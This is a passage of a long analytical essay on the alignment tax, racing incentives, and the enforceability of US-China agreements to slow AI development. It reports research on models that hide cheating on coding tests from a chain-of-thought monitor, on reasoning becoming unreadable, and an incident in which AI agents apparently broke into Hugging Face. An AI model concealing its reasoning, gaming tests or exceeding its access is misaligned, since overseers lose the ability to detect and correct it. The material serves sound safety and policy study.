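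When the rival is rushing, the country has a good reason to rush too. But when the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent. If the country assigns extinction a value of zero, it gains by rushing in that case only if it values a world under its own control more than 1.8 times as much (0.9 / 0.5) as a world shared with the rival, and many governments might not value control that highly.

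Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. The situation is stable if both sides hold back or if both rush. Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will rush can help cause the rival to do so.

A careful project would need much less delay if its rival accepted even part of the alignment tax. In the first illustration, the careful project has a tax of 1 and needs eight months of delay. If the rival accepted a tax of 0.5 for its own protection, it would take 18 months instead of 12, and the careful project would need only two months.

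As Carlsmith acknowledges, this won't work with a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary. It may also be least likely to work with a rival that is behind, as the rival in the model is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Real leaders might be more cautious than the participants, because a superintelligence could kill them, but they would also have much more to win.

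Competition might also make the careful project less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which safety precautions slow every team down. Each team can improve its chance of winning by skipping some precautions, which encourages the others to do the same.

Gan finds that companies choosing separately race through in 18 months, although the 69-month pace would maximise their combined payoff, not counting any harm to the rest of the world. They race because each company gets the full benefit of its own extra speed but bears only part of the added danger. If one company slows to the safer pace by itself, the others slow only part of the way.

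The exact size of the gap means little, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies raced at that speed. But the reason for the gap would apply with other figures. A company that fears its own AI has a reason to accept some of the tax, but usually less than it would agree to if its rivals had to accept it as well.

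## How large the alignment tax is

Today's models already have an alignment tax. Making a model safer can reduce its performance, use extra computing power, delay its release, or restrict what people may do with it. These drawbacks are measured in different units, so nobody can simply add them up, but a developer can sometimes exchange one for another, for example by training a safer model for longer until it performs as well as a less safe one.

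### Lost performance

The earliest results suggested that the tax was small. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that simple ways of making language models helpful, honest and harmless did not compromise the performance of large models. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers to produce InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that this made the model worse at some tests of translation and reading comprehension, but that mixing in some of the original training data greatly reduced the losses. Human raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, so for many customers the tax was negative.

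Later studies found a clearer alignment tax in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason improved its reasoning but made it less safe, and later safety training made it safe again but weakened its reasoning. The researchers tried two sets of safety examples, and according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability. A figure for the tax therefore means little without the level of safety achieved.

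Better engineering can reduce this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies, such as freezing the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning and using safety examples with shorter reasoning. The earlier survey found that such remedies still left a slight loss.

Developers can also start alignment training earlier, during pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added extra text about well-behaved AI at this stage. The models became better aligned, but their average scores on seven standard tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed, while some reasoning scores fell. Part of the difference in scores may have come from a change in the order of the training data.

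An average can hide a much larger loss on one task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight runs of the same training, which used pairs of better and worse answers. On average across the runs, the model lost 0.55 points at extracting information (too little to detect), 3.52 at writing structured data, and 30.16 at a routing task. The mean of these three losses is about 11 points, less than half the loss on routing. Routing suffered most in all eight runs, probably because its answer format was least like that of the training examples. A shortage of relevant examples can't be the whole explanation, because extraction suffered less than structured data even though the training data included no direct examples of extraction and 171 examples relevant to structured data.

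These studies mostly compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, explicitly defines the safety tax as how much a model's reasoning performance drops after safety training. That is a sensible way to compare training methods, but in a race even a careless company does some safety training, so a careful company's disadvantage is only what it loses by doing more.

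However, standard tests miss some of the losses. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites findings that training on human feedback makes a model's answers less varied and its confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right. Less variety may not matter for drafting a letter, but it could matter in research, where an unusual idea is sometimes the valuable one.

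### Extra computing power

Alignment training has sometimes needed little computing power. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Supervising a model while it works could take more computing power in total, because the supervision is repeated every time someone uses the model.

Much of this supervision relies on the chain of thought. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, a person or another AI can read it. But every word uses computing power, so developers have a reason to shorten the chain of thought, and a shorter one may leave out what a monitor needs.

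For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold and tested how well a monitor could predict their behaviour. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But the small model used more computing power to answer, and spending that extra power on the larger model would have produced slightly more capability. The paper calls this a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the tax could differ in other training runs or subjects.

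In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the saving a developer has to give up. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer words, then trained it again so that its reasoning revealed more about its answer. Another AI scored the reasoning from 0 to 4, based on how complete and clear it was.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the saving kept |
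|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Suppose the first round of training had cut the reasoning from 1,000 words to 500. On the science questions, the second round would bring it back to about 600 words and recover over half of the lost readability. That is a modest increase in length for the gain, although the mathematics results were worse and the scores had not fallen far in the first place.

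The same method helped with a model that hid its cheating. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to pass the programming tests it could see while concealing from a monitor that its code didn't really work. The monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. After the corrective training it caught 37.4 per cent of the remaining cheating, still less than half, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Making the reasoning equally long without the corrective training raised detection only to 3.9 per cent, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the improvement.

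Another approach is to let one model solve the problem and train a second to rewrite the solution so it is easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but running the second model takes extra computing power.

The alignment tax would be much larger if designs that don't reason in words, such as neuralese, became far more efficient than those that do. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites several attempts to build them. Kokotajlo's example was five times as efficient. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a scenario in which companies agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. Both figures are hypothetical. With a tenfold gap, a careful company would need ten times its rival's computing power to do the same work.

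It is also uncertain whether unreadable designs will win out. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that models lose a lot of information when they have to put their reasoning into words. But models that feed their internal states back into themselves are harder to train on many chips in parallel, and customers value being able to read the reasoning. For now, developers may lose nothing by keeping the reasoning in words instead of using the practical alternatives.

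Researchers could estimate this tax better if they knew how much hidden reasoning each model design allowed. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how many steps in a row a model can take without writing anything down. If companies published that number along with their models' performance, outsiders could see how much hidden reasoning improved performance.

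### Delay

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the main reasons were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. If a stage of development normally took 12 months, a six-week delay would be a tax of about 0.12.

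Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

The second number is so much smaller because research continues. When pretraining begins in January, it can use six more weeks of improvements in training methods. Meanwhile, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through later stages of training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this later training alone could plausibly turn existing models into a superhuman AI researcher.

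The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six-week delay. If that help would have made research 6 per cent faster, an invented figure, the company would lose about two and a half days of progress.

The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic has lost much less than six weeks of its lead. The delay barely sets it back in the race to dangerous capabilities, for the same reason that it gains the world little time. The delay could still be worthwhile, because the company can improve its security before it has a stronger model that others could steal. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. If so, it lost even less of its lead.

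Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable AI. The philosopher's complaint that this is far too little has some merit.

The critic, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is Häggström (2026), a mathematician who also writes about the philosophy of AI. He assumes there will be six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with the previous model during each wait.

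Lifland estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, which Amodei would like the law to require, by 126 days. These waits have more effect than the pretraining delay because they recur with every new model, and because going without the newest model slows research more as AI does more of it.

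Careless developers lose time as well. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. If accidents regularly interrupt careless projects, a careful project falls behind them by less than the length of its own delays.

### Restricted use

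Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. How much this reduces performance depends on how many requests the safeguards divert and how much worse the weaker model is at them. If they divert 2 per cent of requests, and the weaker model succeeds at 60 per cent of these where Fable 5 would have succeeded at 80, the average success rate falls by 0.4 percentage points. For a customer whose requests all trigger the safeguards, it falls by 20.

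Some of this overhead isn't an alignment tax in Christiano's sense, because a model that did exactly what its user wanted would still need safeguards against malicious users.

Restrictions on use could be the largest part of the alignment tax for a superintelligence that nobody fully trusted. If its owner let it do only mathematics in a sealed facility, as in Carlsmith's example, a careless rival that let a similar system design weapons, run companies and improve AI would have an enormous advantage for as long as the rival kept control of its system.

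### Why the small figures may mislead

Most of these figures measure the alignment tax of making today's models somewhat safer. A plan for superintelligence needs an estimate of the tax for a method that works on superintelligence, and nobody knows of such a method. If a method lowers performance by 2 per cent and then fails when it matters, that 2 per cent doesn't measure the real tax.

The size of the alignment tax depends heavily on whether alignment training carries over to situations it did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should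 act and why.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained directly on cases like those in the test. This improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have underestimated the alignment tax, because the training mostly improved the score rather than the model's safety.

Success of the first kind may be uncommon. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because choosing the right training material may matter more than spending more on it. That would suggest a lower eventual tax if researchers could find material that works on much more capable systems, and could tell that it had worked.

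Without a working method, people have to guess how large the tax is. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Relative to the AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months for the last stage of a full-speed race, one or two extra years would be a tax of about 0.7 to 1.3, and the decade in *AI 2040* would be a tax of nearly 7. These figures differ partly because they reflect different standards of safety, since a greatly reduced risk may still be large.

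Researchers could narrow the range by fixing the standard of safety and measuring the tax of meeting it as models become more capable. Two teams would start with the same pretrained model. Both would try to make it as capable as possible, but the second team's model would also have to pass safety tests that outsiders designed and kept secret, in situations unlike those in its training. The tax would be the extra time and computing power the second team needed to match the first team's capability.

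The trend over several generations of models would be more informative than any single result. If the tax stayed near 5 per cent, a lasting balance would look more plausible. If it doubled with each generation, from 5 per cent to 10 and then 20, it would reach 160 per cent after three more, and governments would have a strong reason to arrange a delay before then. Either trend could still change when testing becomes too dangerous.

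## Whether an agreement would be reached and how long it would last

A large alignment tax would give governments a strong reason to arrange a delay, but they might not act on it. Andrew Critch predicted that they could arrange one after influential outsiders had seen surprising AI abilities short of AGI. The events of 2026 are a partial test of his prediction.

### What the alarms of 2026 produced

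In April, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. Mowshowitz writes that the American government's response would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Although nobody planned the attack, people reacted much as Critch had expected they would if a company deliberately showed its abilities to neutral observers.

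On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call.

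On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

| Step | What it obliges anyone to do |
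|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, September | Nothing, though Anthropic later delayed one of its own models |
| White House accord, September | Nothing by law. Six companies have agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Nothing unless it passes. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development |
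| Amodei's outline for a law, November | Nothing unless Congress adopts it. It includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the December deadline and says minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January. Auditors may find something alarming, but under a voluntary accord nobody has the power to stop a company that ignores the auditors.

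Critch was therefore right about the alarm, although much of it came from inside the companies. He has not yet been proved right about regulation, because none of these steps stops a company from training a model it wants to train. Five months is a short time to pass a law, but a large part of the time left if AI becomes able to replace a company's research staff during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

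Courts might act before Congress does. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five companies to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's existing law against unfair business practices, so a victory would not require new legislation.

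Public opinion is not the main obstacle to an agreement in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Voters also opposed data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in November, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water and pollution. A company can respond to a local ban by building elsewhere, where the ban does not limit what it trains.

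A clearer test of Critch's prediction would be a government blocking a company's training run because of what the resulting model might do.

### Why some people oppose a slowdown

Many people think governments are right to do little. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds *AI 2040* so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Another sceptic, Joshua Saxe, thinks believers should have learned from the example of radiologists, who still have jobs despite predictions that AI would replace them.

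Other sceptics think the danger is real but distant. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. If so, a slowdown that began in 2029 would come two decades early, and the world would give up useful technology for very little safety.

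The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's events, and Todd's comparison of forecasts with results suggests that such groups tend to underestimate AI. Both points weaken the argument based on dates more than they weaken Lee's argument. Lee doubts that great intelligence brings overwhelming power, and a swarm of agents that can break into a company's computers doesn't prove him wrong. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably near, but he agrees that anyone who expects it to be far away should oppose Plan A.

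Another objection is that a slowdown would benefit the companies already in the lead. According to Axios, the presidential adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November outline "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Séb Krier objects to Plan A on similar grounds. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that "a cadre of elites" would decide which research to allow and create "scarcity rents", profits that exist only because the state limits supply.

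The AI Futures Project answers that its plan would significantly reduce the laboratories' profits. This is plausible because companies would have to publish the methods that now give them an advantage. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an outside review that largely supports the plan, predicts that leading companies will dislike it for this reason. The charge is harder to dismiss for rules that let companies keep their secrets, since a large company can afford audits and tests more easily than a small one. Even then, the people who gain from a rule may be right that it is needed.

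### What the United States and China would each have to accept

None of the steps taken in 2026 obliges China to do anything. In June the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in a Hoover Institution working paper that he saw "little sign" of an arms control agreement on AI between the US and China (Ferguson 2026). Before that year's events, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) had put the chance of such a treaty at 17 per cent by 2030, 25 per cent by 2035 and 42 per cent by 2040. The question covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, so the chance of one as strict as Plan A must be lower.

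Fear of a common danger may not be enough to produce an agreement, because the countries would still have to settle who ends up ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A avoids this problem by giving China most of what it would want. Chinese firms would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

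Tom Davidson, a researcher broadly sympathetic to Plan A, shares the worry about American concessions. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he points out that China would nearly catch up in computing power as well as algorithms. If the deal then collapsed and a race began, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has today.

Chinese leaders might also have their own reasons to refuse. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* objected that a deal could make ordinary Chinese citizens far richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and the officials around him, who would decide whether to sign. Someone replied that those leaders would be in more danger if the United States reached superintelligence first, but conceded that they seem to regard AI as merely an important economic and military technology. The danger would be a strong incentive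 only for leaders who expect superintelligence to matter more than that.

History gives some support to both sides. *Plan A by AI 2040* compares the present to the late 1940s, when the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. According to the review, the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from succeeding. The later record is less encouraging, since the superpowers took until 1972 to agree on limits to their nuclear arsenals. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* lists promising technologies that states delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and dozens of national nuclear weapons programmes. These cases show that states can hold back, but restraint was easier in most of them than it would be with AI, because giving up a technology such as nuclear-powered aircraft did not mean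 giving up a large part of the economy.

Kokotajlo expects cooperation to look more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than like a treaty. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he explains that the two countries had been close to enemies, and Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout, yet their staffs constantly worked together. The alliance is a good example of cooperation without trust, but it lasted only about four years and fell apart soon after the common enemy surrendered.

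A small exchange between the United States and China would be better evidence of the prospects for an agreement than another forecast. If the two governments told each other where their main data centres are and allowed a few inspections, a larger agreement would look much more plausible. If the United States refused to let China check even its list of data centres, Plan A would lack its most basic requirement.

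### How many chips a cheat could hide

An agreement would also have to withstand cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a dangerous lead.

The largest data centres are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems with more than 100,000 chips that use as much power as a medium-sized city. But its list, compiled from public data, covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. To find 98.5 per cent of the chips, governments would need inspections and access to private sales records.

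In the version of the story where China cheats, the AI Futures Project assumes a secret project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide by the start of 2029. One reader noticed that the secret project doesn't reach superintelligence until around 2044, and asked why the cheaters would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies were about to finish in one. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is key to progress, and the cheaters would have very little of it.

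A rough calculation supports the reply. Davidson reports the project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Supporters of Plan A say a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. By that estimate, the secret project would need about 11 years to do what would have taken the companies one year.

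The answer depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The table applies the same rule to hidden stocks of different sizes.

| Hidden stock (H100 equivalents) | Time to do one year of the leaders' work |
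|---|---|
| 500,000, the AI Futures Project's assumption | 11 years |
| 660,000, Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 9 years |
| 1.6 million, Epoch AI's upper figure | 5 years |

Inspectors might find many of the smuggled chips in ordinary Chinese data centres, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks most chips break after about five years of use. But the calculation leaves out the methods that honest companies would publish under Plan A, which cheats could also use. The project's figure of a decade is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but a cheat with three times as many hidden chips could be ready halfway through a ten-year deal.

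Governments could test the 98.5 per cent figure before relying on it. One agency could hide a known number of chips and challenge inspectors to find them. Governments could also compare the number of chips factories report shipping with the number inspectors have located.

### How better algorithms help a cheat

Even a perfect count of the chips would gradually become less useful, because better algorithms reduce the number a cheater needs. According to estimates collected by Peter Barnett of MIRI in *The Closing Window* (2026), the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

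Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that inspectors ignore clusters of 16 chips or fewer, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty. The number of chips needed would have to fall by a factor of 6,250 before someone could train the model in the same time without inspectors noticing.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
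| 1.5-fold, an invented figure for tightly restricted research | 22 |
| 3-fold | 8 |
| 10-fold | 4 |
| 60-fold | 2 |

The faster rates come from a period when companies were doing as much research as they could, so progress under an agreement should be slower. Some improvements also work only on very large systems and would be of little use to someone with 16 chips. Even so, a long agreement would also have to slow research, as MIRI's draft would.

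To slow the invention of new AI methods, Plan A relies partly on making companies publish them, so that companies lose interest in inventing them. A critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead restrict publication, because breakthroughs such as the transformer spread when companies gave them away. Another commenter reports that Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's authors, has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. This seems right, since a company might still profit from a new method for a few months before others caught up.

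Researchers could measure the rate of progress by training models to the same standard every year and recording the computing power they used. Governments could then see how quickly the limit was becoming less effective and lower it in time. However, these measurements would not include progress made in a secret laboratory.

### How long arms-control agreements last

Alexander's case for finishing the work within a decade or two rests on three nuclear agreements, but a longer list is somewhat more hopeful.

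| Agreement | In force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice that it would leave |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to the present | Still in force, though North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
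| START | 1994–2009 | It expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty then expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew |

All but the Iran deal lasted more than ten years, which would be long enough for Plan A. Only two lasted more than thirty, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came close. The list still makes treaties look more successful than they are, because it contains only famous ones that governments managed to sign.

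A treaty can also last a long time without everyone obeying it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after it took effect. The convention had no inspections. Barnett considers the START treaties, which did have them, evidence that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive monitoring.

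What happens after an agreement ends matters as much as how long it lasts. When New START expired, neither the United States nor Russia could multiply its arsenal within a month, so both had time to negotiate. If an AI agreement ended, a country that still had its AI chips might not leave its rivals that time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, describes a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project.

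### What becomes harder to undo

Governments that wait for clearer evidence of danger may no longer be able to act on it. *The Closing Window*, which MIRI published in June 2026, examines 15 developments that could make it harder to restrain AI and rates how easily people could reverse each one.

| How easily people could reverse it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights become public |
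| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; training works across scattered small clusters; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | States refuse inspections; companies gain political influence; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

The obstacles that seem largest today, such as refusal to allow inspections, are mostly in the last row. A crisis could change a president's mind within a week, but it couldn't undo the spread of knowledge about algorithms. Governments might therefore become willing to stop AI only after they had lost the practical means to do so.

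Much of Barnett's argument depends on how many more chips it takes to train a model than to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. So once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch far smaller clusters.

Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because a government that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that training produces) take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training and spread them across many chips.

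Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could greatly speed up the development of a directly harmful one. By that standard, Plan A's expert-level AIs would be catastrophically dangerous, and both countries would have to control them for years in data centres around the world. MIRI's draft treaty would avoid this problem by stopping AI development earlier, if there is still time.

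Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett advises governments to act early. This reasoning would have been equally valid ten years ago, so it sets no limit on how early they should act. It is more persuasive for the measures he proposes, most of which are cheap. Governments would track existing chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, develop devices that report where a chip is and what it is doing, and require companies to report dangerous abilities. These measures would be somewhat useful even if governments never ordered a halt.

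### The danger stored up by waiting

A slowdown can also make the collapse of an agreement more dangerous. Davidson raises this concern about Plan A, which would hold back new training methods from about 2030 but let companies keep building data centres. If the deal broke down, they could use all the new chips for an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project expects the world's AI computing power to grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, an explosion that would have taken *T* years in 2030 would take

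*T* / 5<sup>*n*</sup>

years after *n* tenfold increases. By 2033 *n* is 2, so it would happen 25 times faster, and a year would shrink to about 15 days. By 2040 *n* is 4. It would then happen about 600 times faster, and a year would shrink to about 14 hours.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase | A one-year explosion in 2033 | A one-year explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times, the AI Futures Project's estimate | 15 days | 14 hours |
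| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 weeks |

The last two rows use invented figures to show how much depends on the estimate. Nobody has tested the estimate over a 10,000-fold range, and it may well fail there, because some steps in AI research have to happen one after another however many chips are available. But even three weeks would leave governments little time to respond.

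Under Plan A, research as well as chips could contribute to a fast intelligence explosion. Researchers could publish methods that regulators considered too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough computing power for a fast explosion, and each might be tempted to start one for fear that somebody else would.

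How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deal has a 50 per cent chance of lasting and would cut the risk of catastrophe by four-fifths if it did. Someone who puts the original risk at 90 per cent, and thinks a collapse would raise it to 95, should want the deal, because it lowers the overall risk to about 57 per cent. Someone who puts the original risk at 10 per cent, and thinks a collapse would raise it to 60, should refuse, because the deal raises the overall risk to 31 per cent. Davidson notes that the second case is most likely if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented a fast explosion.

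*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main source of risk. Researchers would keep studying alignment while the deal lasted, so they would understand it better when an intelligence explosion began than they do now. People and AIs would also have some say in how fast it went. This is a good reply if the deal collapses late, after productive research, but a much weaker one if it collapses in 2033, when computing power has already grown 100-fold and researchers have had only three or four years.

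Developers could narrow the disagreement by giving teams of AI researchers the same problems with one, ten and a hundred times the computing power, and measuring how much faster they progressed. If the speed-up were closer to twofold than fivefold, the danger from extra chips would be much smaller.

### Whether either side would destroy the chips

The AI Futures Project's main proposal for dealing with the tinder is mutually assured compute destruction, which would let each country destroy the other's new data centres. Davidson doubts it would work, for three reasons.

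- **Noticing in time.** If an intelligence explosion takes days, a rival that needs days to detect it may be too late. The cheat could also copy its model and new methods out of the data centre before losing the chips. Millions of expert-level AIs could help it look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Davidson would have AIs everywhere refuse such work.
- **Destroying the chips quickly.** The cheat could secretly disable the shutdown devices in its chips and fly in troops to defend the buildings. A third power makes matters worse. If some European data centres were within reach only of China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together.
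- **Choosing to do it.** If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep them and race. Only the first choice brings certain and immediate economic losses.

He is most concerned about the last problem, and the comparison with nuclear weapons makes it look worse. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it discourages them from destroying the chips of a country that cheats, which is the punishment that is supposed to enforce the agreement.

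China would also have a special reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would weaken its own position in the race that followed. In Plan A's version of 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States. But each country would keep a reserve of chips that the other couldn't destroy, based on what it had before the deal, and China's reserve would have only a tenth as much computing power as the American one.

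The countries would have to destroy the data centres and also the robots and chip factories that could soon replace them. By then, robots and chip factories might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson recalls that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects vastly more pressure against a decision to destroy so much.

The threat would therefore become less credible as it became more necessary. A country that carried it out in 2031 would lose only a year or two of new chips, but there would not yet be many chips to remove. By 2040 there would be an enormous number, and removing them would ruin the economy.

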